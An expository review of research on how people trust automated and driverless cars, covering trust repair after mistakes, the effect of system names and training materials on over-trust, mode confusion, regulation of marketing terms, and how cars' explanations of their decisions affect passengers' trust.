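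Adding a reason to an apology seems to help. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, cites an experiment by Pei and colleagues in which an apology with an explanation reduced distrust more than an apology alone. The reason given also matters. Kox (2025) had people carry out a simulated military mission with a partner, either a virtual human or a robot, that led them into danger. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, people again saw it as able, well-meaning and honest. When it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, only their belief in its ability recovered.

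Admitting the failure restored people's belief in the partner's ability, which is strange from the point of view of calibration because failing to detect a threat is evidence of poor ability. A passenger might likewise feel reassured on hearing that the car had not seen a cyclist, even though its detection had not improved.

Findings conflict on whether robots repair trust better by accepting blame or by shifting it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which robots that apologized and accepted responsibility did better than robots that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than saying nothing. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best. If the navigation result holds for cars, a company would have a commercial reason to blame the weather or other drivers even when its software was at fault.

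*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts to repair trust, and that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Esterwood, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, also caution that trust repair strategies don't always work for unmanned ground vehicles.

### When the fault remains

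Whether a repair message should restore trust depends on whether the fault has been fixed. In one message used in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), the robot explained that a smudge had interfered with its cameras and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. In another it said, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." If the lens really is clean, people have good reason to trust the robot again, but the promise alone gives them none, because a robot with a dirty lens could make it too.

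In an invented example, a car handles 99% of junctions correctly in ordinary light but 70% when the sun is low. It makes a mistake in low sun, and a passenger who doesn't know the cause now expects it to handle 85% correctly in any light. The car then either apologizes or explains that low sun affects its cameras.

| | Capability | Trust after the mistake | Trust after an apology | Trust after the explanation |
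|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Low sun | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The apology brings trust closer to capability in ordinary light, but in low sun it increases over-trust from 0.15 to 0.25. The explanation nearly removes the error in both conditions. If engineers later fix the cameras so that the car's success rate in low sun is also 0.99, a passenger who still expects 0.72 will under-trust it by 0.27, so passengers need to be told about the fix.

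Experiments on trust repair often leave the fault in place. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, a robot brought people the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts. Depending on the condition, it apologized, made a promise, denied the mistake or said nothing each time. Each condition had 80 people, including one in which the robot made no errors. Any message that raised trust to the level of the error-free condition would have caused over-trust, because the robot was still getting every third box wrong. According to *When Robots Say No*, repair strategies in an earlier experiment with repeated errors did not restore trust to its starting level, which is a good outcome when the robot keeps making mistakes. The two-by-two test of good and poor cars would also work for repair messages, with a repaired robot and a faulty one in place of the two cars.

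## Names, instructions and over-trust in cars that still need a driver

Before their first drive, people form beliefs about a car from advertising, online research, dealers, news reports and friends, according to *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020). Singer and Jenness cite interviews with salespeople for six car brands around Boston, many of whom described safety-critical systems inadequately or wrongly.

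These beliefs can also stop drivers from learning what the car can do. Someone who thinks the automation can't handle heavy rain will switch it off when the rain starts and won't find out whether it could.

### What a name suggests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization, tested whether a name alone changes what drivers think is safe. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five names for supervised systems then on sale, without naming the carmaker or describing the system. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other four names (Super Cruise, Traffic Jam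 Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

Drivers' answers about taking their hands off the wheel were nearly the opposite of what the systems allowed. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five that let drivers do this without getting a warning, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Tesla described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature" in its manual. Judging by the names, drivers over-trusted Autopilot in this respect and under-trusted Super Cruise.

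The survey doesn't isolate the effect of the word "Autopilot", because Autopilot had been in the news for years by 2018 and some respondents were probably recalling what they had heard about Tesla. The survey also recorded people's opinions, not how much drivers rely on these systems.

### Two descriptions of the same car

Singer and Jenness recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never used supervised automation, and had them drive a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise on the road with its badges covered. Half learned that the system was called "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned that it was called "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. The DriveAssist booklet had a photograph of a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive booklet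 showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. Both versions included the important safety information and contained nothing false.

After the training, 88 of the 90 correctly answered that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. But the groups disagreed about what the car could do. Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, and for all eight the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid the crash by itself. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's 2020 summary of the study gives the example of a construction worker standing in the road, which all the training materials stated the system could not respond to.

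Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. Near the halfway point the system handed back control without advance notice.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% of the time | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, all measured stretches | 77% of the time | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all measured stretches | 54% of the time | 70% |
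| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 6% of drivers | 23% |
| Knew afterwards that the system ignores cars alongside | 84% of drivers | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% of drivers | 42% |

The system allowed participants to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so was not misuse. The slow responses are more worrying, but the evidence for them is weaker. Singer and Jenness had set four seconds as the limit for an acceptable response, and the two groups did not reliably differ by that standard. The experiment also can't show how much the name contributed, because the photographs, the wording and the narrator's tone of voice changed along with it.

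The cautious description seems mostly to have lowered trust rather than improved calibration. The AutonoDrive group was reliably more confident about seven of 18 everyday driving situations and leaned the same way on the other 11. Yet the groups differed on only one of 17 factual questions about operating the system. The descriptions seem to have changed people's general confidence while teaching them much the same facts. Lower confidence was an improvement here because the car couldn't handle many of the situations, but the same description of a better car might have led people to trust it too little.

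Driving brought the two groups closer together, as Singer and Jenness expected, but it did so by increasing over-trust. The number of collision scenarios on which the groups differed fell from eight to three because the DriveAssist drivers became more confident, while the AutonoDrive drivers did not reliably change. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the car to slow for a tight bend when its speed was set too high rose from 27% to 62%. The route was a quiet motorway with wide shoulders, so they had little reason to doubt the car.

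In an earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems from 2013, which Singer and Jenness summarize, drivers' beliefs about adaptive cruise control became more accurate as they used it. The 51 participants read an accurate, an overstated or an understated account of the system, which keeps a set speed and distance, and then used it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Those who had read the overstated account ended up trusting the system least. The two experiments' results may differ because the drivers met different situations.

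The way a car's automation is introduced can change how much people rely on it, as well as what they believe about it. In *Introduction matters*, a 2018 simulator experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, 40 people received information that either promoted or lowered trust before a 17-minute drive with conditional automation. Singer and Jenness report that the trust-promoted group spent more time looking at another task, intervened less often when the car's driving was questionable, responded more slowly in an emergency, and were more likely to crash. They were allowed to look at the other task, but their slower emergency responses were less safe, and no difference in the car justified them.

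### Showing people how it works

Singer and Jenness also compared three ways of training drivers. Within each group, some people read a booklet, some watched a video, and some sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a motorway. People liked the demonstration and found it more useful than the video for learning how to switch the system on. But only 70% of those who had the demonstration knew that the system would steer only on a limited-access highway, compared with 97% of those who read the booklet or watched the video.

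They also drove with more confidence. Their feet were away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% after the booklet and 49% after the video, and they were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. Watching someone sit back and let the car drive may teach a passenger that this is safe, even if the demonstrator explains the car's limits afterwards.

### Teaching people a car's limits

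Specific knowledge of a car's limits might calibrate trust better than a change of emphasis. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulator in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*. Of the 56 people they recruited, 48 completed the study. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car and held an emergency stop button. Each ten-minute ride contained five hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly changing direction and stepping in front of the car. A high-capability car could handle four of the five hazards and a low-capability car only one. To make participants care about the outcome, the researchers awarded points for time in automated mode and for necessary stops. They deducted 200 points for a needless stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the ride.

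Twelve people rode twice in the high-capability car and 21 rode twice in the low-capability one. Before the second ride, a researcher read them a script about the car's limits and the reasons for them. One script explained that the supplier had saved money on the camera, which would work poorly in fog or when a pale object was against a bright sky. Khastgir and colleagues included the reasons so that people could work out where else the camera might fail.

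| | Low capability, before | Low capability, after | High capability, before | High capability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per ride | 0.48 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Crashes per ride | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The trust ratings don't support Khastgir and colleagues' conclusion that the information helped people calibrate their trust. Trust rose by 16.3 points in the high-capability car and 33.0 in the low-capability one, so the gap between the cars shrank from 21.8 points to 5.1. This narrowing just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) and could be chance, but better calibration should have widened the gap or at least preserved it. Khastgir and colleagues note that a manufacturer could infer from such results that it can sell a poor system and win trust by explaining it, though they warn against taking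 that approach too far.

Participants' behavior was more encouraging. Everyone in the low-capability car crashed on the first ride, but only 38% did on the second. They also made many more needless stops. They relied on the car less, even though they rated their trust in it twice as high.

The wording of the question may explain this. Before the ratings, participants heard that trust in the system meant believing that it does "what it says on the box". A car that drives poorly after a researcher describes it as poor fits that definition, so the ratings may have measured how well the car matched its description. The crashes probably affected the ratings too, since everyone in the low-capability car gave their first rating just after one.

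It is also hard to attribute the whole fall in crashes to the script, because people had already met these hazards on the first ride and may have been ready for them. A comparison group of 15 took two rides without any information, but they switched cars in between, so their results don't show the effect of a second ride in the same car. Most of the crashes happened because people pressed the button too late rather than not at all. Khastgir and colleagues suspect that people also need information from the car during the ride.

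In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues showed 48 people in Texas the same training video, then gave each of them four simulated drives. Two drives used conditional automation, and two used a driverless system that people could also drive manually. For half the participants, the car beeped and an icon flashed yellow when the car met something difficult, such as faded lane markings.

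Average scores on a test of how the systems worked rose from 43.5% before the video to 60.7% after it. There was no comparison group that skipped the video, so part of that rise may have come from taking the test twice. The warnings had no detectable effect on either understanding or trust. One possible reason is that the same warning appeared in both systems, although only the conditional one drove unsteadily, so the warning couldn't help people judge which system needed them.

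How the systems drove had a clearer effect. After the second drive with each, average trust was appropriately lower for the conditional system, which had failed to follow a bend, than for the driverless one (3.28 against 3.65 out of 7). Understanding also diverged, to 58.0% for the conditional system and 73.8% for the driverless one, even though the conditional system was the one that might need people's help.

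Training can also teach people to recognize a problem without understanding it. IIHS gave half of a group of 80 people a short lesson on the dashboard icons in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class, then showed the whole group videos filmed from behind the wheel. Most of the untrained people struggled to tell when lane-centring was inactive. Many of the trained people could tell, but often couldn't say why it had stopped. Most people in both groups were confused when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect.

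### Looking at the hazard and still crashing

Even an attentive driver who has heard about the automation's limits may fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. The car had driven well for half an hour, so they presumably expected it to deal with the object.

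The 28% includes people who hit the bag, which some drivers might reasonably have thought harmless. Even so, the result is a problem for cars that check attention with a camera or a steering-wheel sensor, because these can detect whether a driver is looking ahead or holding the wheel but not whether the driver is waiting for the car to brake.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, also found that drivers using hands-off supervised automation began responding to hazards later than when they drove manually, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before the hazard had fully developed.

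### Which mode is the car in?

Drivers may understand each level of automation and still be wrong about which one is on. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) had 16 people drive a car on a road in Gothenburg, Sweden, for about 45 minutes. The car offered supervised automation, which required them to keep their hands on the wheel, and conditional automation, which didn't. A researcher explained both levels beforehand.

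Five of the 16 participants took their hands off during supervised driving, and three kept their hands on during conditional driving. Kim considers several explanations for the first group, only some of which are over-trust. These participants may not have understood the instructions, may have been testing the car, or may have thought conditional automation was on. They may also have got used to letting go and carried the habit over.

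Kim tested two dashboard designs, and people made mistakes with both. After a take-over request, three people were unsure which mode they were in. They expected the car to return to the supervised automation they had used earlier, but it had returned to fully manual driving. Three people also switched off the supervised automation by accident when they pressed a pedal, and didn't understand why it had stopped. A driver in this position might wait for the car to slow down when nothing is controlling its speed, even if their view of the automation is accurate. Kim argues that better displays can only partly help if the rules for switching between modes are confusing.

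### Months of use and a fatal crash

Supervised systems still often need help. AAA (2025), the US motoring organization, tested several in heavy traffic and counted notable events, such as responding badly when another vehicle cut in. These happened on average every 2.3 miles, or about every seven minutes, with systems that required hands on the wheel. With hands-off systems, they happened every 7.2 miles, or about every 20 minutes. The hands-off systems did better, but their drivers also got fewer reminders that the car had limits.

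Drivers seem to relax as they get used to the automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten people using a Volvo S90 with a supervised system called Pilot Assist. After a month they were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start, and more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how it had coded the video. The sample is small, and a behaviour that is very rare at first can easily become 17 times as common.

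Tesla drivers describe similar lapses in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study of people who used Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, the company's more advanced system. One recalled forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another found it hard to prove their hands were on the wheel without turning Autopilot off by accident. A check meant to prevent over-reliance can therefore cause the kind of unintended mode change Kim observed.

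In 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on hit the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Singer and Jenness note that the US National Transportation Safety Board cited over-reliance on the system as a factor. The board also faulted the lorry driver for failing to give way. One board member, Christopher Hart, worried that drivers in general might conclude from the name "autopilot" that "they need not pay any attention to the ...". Nobody established that the name had misled the driver in this crash.

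IIHS lists two more fatal Tesla crashes, in California in 2018 and Florida in 2019, in which Autopilot was on and the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. These details are consistent with over-reliance, but we can't tell from them what the drivers believed the car would do.

### Rules on names and driver information

Regulators have started to restrict what companies can say about these systems. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence.

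The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve words and symbols for vehicles it has authorized as self-driving. It also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to protect, and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires manufacturers of supervised driving systems to give drivers clear information, free of charge, about how the system works. It also prohibits them from misleading customers about the system's capabilities, limits or level of automation. These rules hold only in countries that apply the regulation, and the United States does not.

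Rules like these would be hard to apply to the AutonoDrive materials. The materials included every important warning and no false statements, so a regulator checking them line by line would have found nothing to correct. A ban on confusing people about whether a car drives itself might not cover them either, because nearly everyone who saw them knew that the driver had to stay alert. The mistaken beliefs were about which hazards the car could handle. The UN wording on capabilities and limits comes closest to covering such beliefs, but to find the problem, a regulator would probably have to test what drivers believed after reading the materials.

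## Explaining driving decisions: content, timing and form

A driver can learn from a manual that fog affects the car's cameras, but not why the car has just braked on a clear road. Designers try to provide this missing information through explanations, messages that give a reason for something the car does. Explanations might help people recognise which situations the car handles well, or just make them feel better about whatever it does.

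### From decision to sentence

*A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) describes software that explains the actions of a simulated driverless car. The software uses a decision tree, a model that predicts the car's next action by working through questions about the scene, such as whether a traffic light is red. The researchers trained the model on labelled driving data. The software then works in five steps.

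1. The tree predicts an action from a description of the car's surroundings.
2. The software compares this prediction with what the car actually does.
3. If the two match, it traces the path that led to the prediction and lists the factors along it.
4. It scores the importance of each factor and discards those below a set threshold.
5. It combines the remaining factors and fills in a sentence template, which has slots for the car's action, the object that caused it and the object's location.

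If the prediction is wrong, the software applies fixed rules to the simulator's own record of the scene.

For the scores, Omeiza and colleagues use a method called Tree SHAP, which measures how much the prediction changes when the tree receives one more piece of information. The size of the change can depend on what information the tree already has, so the method averages over every possibility. With N factors, the score of factor i is

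score(i) = (1/N) × Σ [f(S and i) − f(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

Here f is the predicted chance of the action, S ranges over every set of the other factors, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of those sets of the same size as S.

Suppose the car stops at a red light with no vehicle ahead, and these are the only two factors in the path. The figures are invented.

| Information given to the tree | Predicted chance of stopping |
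|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.20 |
| The light is red | 0.90 |
| The lane ahead is clear | 0.10 |
| Both factors | 0.88 |

The red light raises the prediction by 0.70 on its own and by 0.78 when added after the lane information, so its score is the average, 0.74. The clear lane lowers the prediction by 0.10 on its own and by 0.02 when added after the light, so its score is −0.06. If the threshold is 0.10, only the light is included in the explanation, and the template produces "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane."

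Passengers can easily check this sentence against the scene, but it explains the tree's prediction, and the tree is separate from the software that drives the car. For example, the car might brake for an obstacle that isn't there just as the light ahead turns red. The tree would also predict a stop, so the message would tell passengers about the red light and hide the false alarm that made the car brake.

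The fallback rules would also be harder to use on a real road, because the car would have only its own detections, which may be wrong, instead of a simulator's perfect record of the scene.

*What's Happening* (2025) presents a system in which a fine-tuned language model writes the explanations and can vary its wording to suit the listener. Passengers get the explanations as text and voice, alongside a map and a bird's-eye view of the traffic. But the model can produce any reason that fits the scene, whereas a template can mention only factors on the tree's path. If the car slows beside a cyclist because the speed limit has dropped, the model might write that the car is giving the cyclist room. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the model the driving software's actual reason and checking the explanation against it.

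Passengers may not notice when a car's explanation for a decision is made up. Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones, so good ratings from passengers don't show that an explanation was true.

### What the car is doing, and why

"Car is braking" mostly repeats what people can feel, whereas "Obstacle ahead" gives them a reason. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) compared these messages in a simulator. Each of 64 students drove a 12-km course in a car that braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as debris or a jaywalker, but left the rest of the driving to them. Before the car braked, one group heard a voice say what the car was doing, one heard why, one heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead") and one heard nothing.

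Students who heard the reason for the car's action, whether or not they were also told the action itself, rated the car more highly than those who didn't (24.3 against 21.4). Koo and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, but the score combines ratings of how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable the car seemed. Only "reliable" comes close to trust as researchers usually define it, and a car could seem dominant without seeming trustworthy.

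The effect on driving was narrower. Of the six measures Koo and colleagues recorded, including collisions and missed stop signs, only the number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road differed reliably. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over it 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Among drivers who weren't told what the car was doing, hearing why made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. That is plausible, but they didn't ask drivers who they thought was responsible. Testing six measures also increases the odds of a chance finding.

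Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers the most anxious. This result is hard to rely on because the published averages suggest the opposite under the scoring described in the paper.

The experiment didn't test drivers' understanding, although the paper's subtitle refers to improving "driver understanding". "Obstacle ahead" tells a driver that the car has detected something, but the researchers didn't check whether drivers learned which obstacles it could detect. They also tested only one braking system, so they couldn't tell whether the higher ratings were deserved.

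Later research mostly favours giving reasons. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a 2025 systematic review of 59 articles published up to April 2024, concludes that explaining the car's reasoning works better than describing its actions. But the review assesses explanations largely by their effects on trust, acceptance and situational awareness, rather than by whether they calibrate trust.

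An experiment on real roads suggests that passengers may not need to be given reasons for the car's actions. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) used mixed reality to add explanations to the view from a moving vehicle. The displays showed what the car had detected, which parts of the scene its software was weighting most heavily, or both. Displaying the detections gave no reasons for the car's actions, but it improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and usability and their awareness of the situation, without adding mental effort. Greater trust and awareness of traffic do not show that passengers knew when the car was likely to fail.

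In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang found that 39 drivers in a simulator preferred more information, but that it might slow their responses to hazards. In Koo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, drivers stayed on the road best with the longest message. This may be because the students in Koo's experiment were already steering, while people using conditional automation who have to take over may need to take in both the message and the road before they can act. In either case, drivers' preferences are a poor guide to which message is safest.

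### A reason is not a limit

A passenger who hears 20 correct messages about red lights has good evidence that the car recognises red lights in the conditions of that ride. But the passenger has learned almost nothing about whether the car would recognise one against a low sun, because the messages explained the car's actions without describing what could prevent them.

A message such as "Slowing because fog is reducing camera range" would be more informative because it names a condition that makes the car less capable, as did the script Khastgir and colleagues read out before the ride.

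Researchers could use the two-by-two test of good and poor cars to check whether explanations help people tell them apart. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* notes that earlier research on automation reached mixed conclusions about how transparency and reliability interact, so we can't assume that people will trust a car less when its explanations come with poor driving.

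### Before or after the action

The 2025 review recommends explaining an action before the car takes it, though it calls for more research on the best timing. Koo and colleagues argue that advance messages let drivers respond to the situation and show them that the car has a good reason for taking control. But their experiment used only advance messages, so it didn't compare them with later ones.

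Explaining early could also help passengers calibrate their trust, because they can treat an advance message as a prediction. If the car announces that it will stop for a pedestrian and then stops, the passenger has some evidence that it detected the pedestrian and responded to it. If it keeps going instead, the passenger knows that something is wrong. A later explanation is harder to test because the software can fit a reason to whatever the car did.

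Emergencies leave too little time for a spoken explanation before the car acts. "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes about two and a half seconds to say, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time. If a child runs out 20 metres ahead, the car has to brake before the sentence is finished. A short sound or a two-word message might still help a driver who is supervising the car. A passenger in a driverless car can't help brake, so the full explanation can wait until the car has stopped.

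Designers also have to decide whether to explain everything or only the difficult moments. Kim and colleagues compared displays that were always on with ones that appeared only in risky situations. They found that designers could use an estimate of traffic risk to time the explanations, particularly when passengers were overwhelmed with information.

Showing explanations only at risky moments could improve resolution, because passengers would know the situation was difficult when the display appeared. But if the software underestimated a risk, the display would stay off, and passengers might wrongly assume that all was well.

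### Speech, text and pictures

Passengers can hear a spoken explanation while looking at a phone, while text lets them read at their own pace or ignore the message. Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, compared the two with 36 people in a virtual reality simulation of a car designed to drive anywhere without human help. Trust rose more with spoken explanations than with written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few people, Avgousti could easily have missed a modest effect, so this doesn't show that the two forms work equally well. The result is also about trust, not passengers' knowledge of the car's limits.

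The 2025 review recommends combining forms only when each adds different information, and otherwise using visual explanations alone. For example, a voice might say that the car is waiting for an ambulance while the screen shows where the ambulance is. Displaying a sentence and also reading it aloud adds no information, though it may help passengers who can't see or hear well.

The advice to use visual explanations suits passengers better than drivers, because a driver who reads a screen has to look away from the road. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) cites studies in which in-car voice systems also measurably distracted people. It cites other evidence that speech can increase trust and make a car seem more human, so a comparison of voice with text may partly measure the appeal of the voice.

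### Risk and surprise

Explanations seem to matter most when the car does something unexpected. In *Information vs situation* (2025), an online study from Uppsala University, 206 licensed drivers followed two illustrated stories about an automated car. In one, another vehicle cut in on a busy motorway and the car made an emergency stop. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. Half the drivers saw a simple display with navigation and speed. The others saw all the information the car was processing and the action it recommended.

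Trust was similar with both displays at the start of each story. When the car slowed down in the suburbs, trust fell among people with the simple display but stayed steady among those with the detailed one. The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the detailed display would have the higher trust score about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. On the motorway, trust fell in both groups, but further with the simple display.

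The car was right to slow down near a school, so the detailed display seems to have prevented an undeserved loss of trust. But the car never slowed down for a bad reason in either story, so the study can't show whether the same information would have helped people notice a mistake or reassured them about that too.

The effect on reliance was weaker. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, from taking over the driving to letting the car continue while they checked their phones. The two groups' answers differed reliably in only one of the six scenes, the unexplained slowdown. The answers also measured only what people imagined doing while looking at a picture.

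*Information vs situation* also describes an experiment by Ha et al. (2020) in which the effect of explanations on trust depended on perceived risk. When perceived risk was low, people trusted the car most if they were told what caused its action, and least if they received no explanation. When it was high, the order reversed.

Naming a danger may lower trust by drawing attention to it. A passenger who hears that the car swerved to avoid an oncoming lorry may learn for the first time how close the lorry was. If the car handles oncoming lorries less reliably than ordinary traffic, the explanation has improved resolution, since the passenger's trust better reflects differences in the car's reliability. But if it handles both equally well, the explanation has caused under-trust. Perceived risk doesn't show which is true, because how frightening a situation feels to a passenger can differ from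 how difficult it is for the car.

In the Uppsala study, by contrast, more information went with higher trust, even when another vehicle cut in. The two studies are hard to compare because the Uppsala display added far more than a cause, and participants could look at it for as long as they liked, which a passenger in a swerving car can't do.

### What the passenger is doing

A passenger watching the road may not need to hear about a pedestrian they can see, and one watching a film may not want to hear about a slight delay. Hamid and colleagues tested whether a car should allow for this. They put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a driverless car in virtual reality. In one set of rides, the car gave a spoken message as soon as each event began. In the other, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and the passenger's activity. The researchers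 had fixed these choices in advance, so no software made them during the rides.

After each event, participants gave ratings from 1 to 7. Each pair of figures below lists the car that always spoke immediately first and the selective car second.

| Activity and event | Selective car | Interruption | Trust in the decision to speak or not | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road: pedestrian crosses | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 5.29, 4.63 | 4.71, 2.39 |
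| Watching the road: roadworks | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 5.05, 4.71 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Phone task with breaks: emergency vehicle | Spoke at once | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.56 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Phone task with breaks: later arrival time | Waited | 4.02, 2.56 | 4.44, 4.88 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Watching a video: drop-off point blocked | Waited | 4.34, 2.51 | 4.73, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Watching a video: slight slowdown | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 4.29, 4.98 | 3.56, 2.44 |

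The selective car was much less disruptive. Delaying a message seems to have been a better compromise than omitting it, because it reduced interruption without reliably reducing usefulness. But the selective car handled each event in only one way, so we can't tell how passengers would have rated a delayed message about the pedestrian.

For the emergency vehicle, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, yet participants found it more of an interruption from the selective car (2.46 against 1.90). Perhaps a voice is more noticeable in a car that is usually quiet. The difference gives a rough idea of how far the ratings can shift for reasons other than the message or its timing.

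Average trust was almost identical for the two cars (4.95 and 4.96), but these ratings are weak evidence of how much participants trusted the cars' driving. Participants rated whether they trusted the car's "communication decision", so someone could give a high score to a car that spoke at the right times but drove badly. For usefulness, they rated whether the communication helped them understand the event. Neither rating measured whether they understood the car's limits, and the other results concern interruption and whether the timing was appropriate.

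Participants' comments bear more directly on calibration. Some were happy for the car to stay silent about things they could see through the windscreen, but others wanted to know that the car had detected those things too. One participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." A passenger can see a pedestrian and feel the car slow down, but can't be sure that the pedestrian is the reason. Several participants thought a short acknowledgement would be enough, with any details left until later.

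People who already trusted automated vehicles were more comfortable with the selective car. Participants' trust before the study had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in their trust ratings from one car to the other. So if a car offered a quiet setting, the passengers who trusted it most would probably be the ones to choose it. For some of them that trust would be justified, but those who trusted the car too much would hear fewer of the messages that could reveal a mistake, such as an announcement about a cyclist when the person crossing is on foot.

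## What happens when explanations are wrong or vague

A car can drive well while its explanations are wrong. For example, it might stop in time for a pedestrian but tell its passengers it has detected a cyclist. Passengers who can see the pedestrian then have to decide whether the mistake affects their safety. Designers could avoid such mistakes by making the messages too vague to be wrong, but passengers would then learn less about what the car has detected.

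### Three rides in a car that drove safely

Omeiza and colleagues used their explanation software to compare vague messages with specific ones. They put 39 people aged 18 to 59 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person took three rides of about four to five minutes through a simulated city in a driverless car. The car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on every ride.

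On one ride, the spoken messages were vague, using "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to vans, "road user" for pedestrians, and "traffic sign" for traffic lights of any colour, so passengers couldn't tell when the car had misidentified something. On another ride, the messages were specific, and one of the 22 was wrong, describing a car as a van. The researchers took this error rate of about 5% from published results for detection software. On the remaining ride, 12 of 24 specific messages were wrong. For example, passengers heard that the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, when the light was green.

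During the rides, participants could press a button whenever the driving or an explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride, they rated from 1 to 7 how safe and how anxious they had felt, and how much they had wanted to take control, which the car didn't allow.

| | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
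| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Perceived safety differed reliably only between the two rides with specific messages, one with 5% errors and the other with 50%. Anxiety was reliably higher and button presses were reliably more frequent on the ride with 50% errors than on either of the others. The wish to take control was reliably stronger with 50% errors than with vague messages, but not reliably stronger than with 5% errors.

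Omeiza and colleagues' tests don't support the claim in the abstract of their 2024 preprint that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. In the published version, they claim only that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer. Average perceived safety was 1.03 points higher with vague explanations than with 50% errors, but the difference was not statistically significant.

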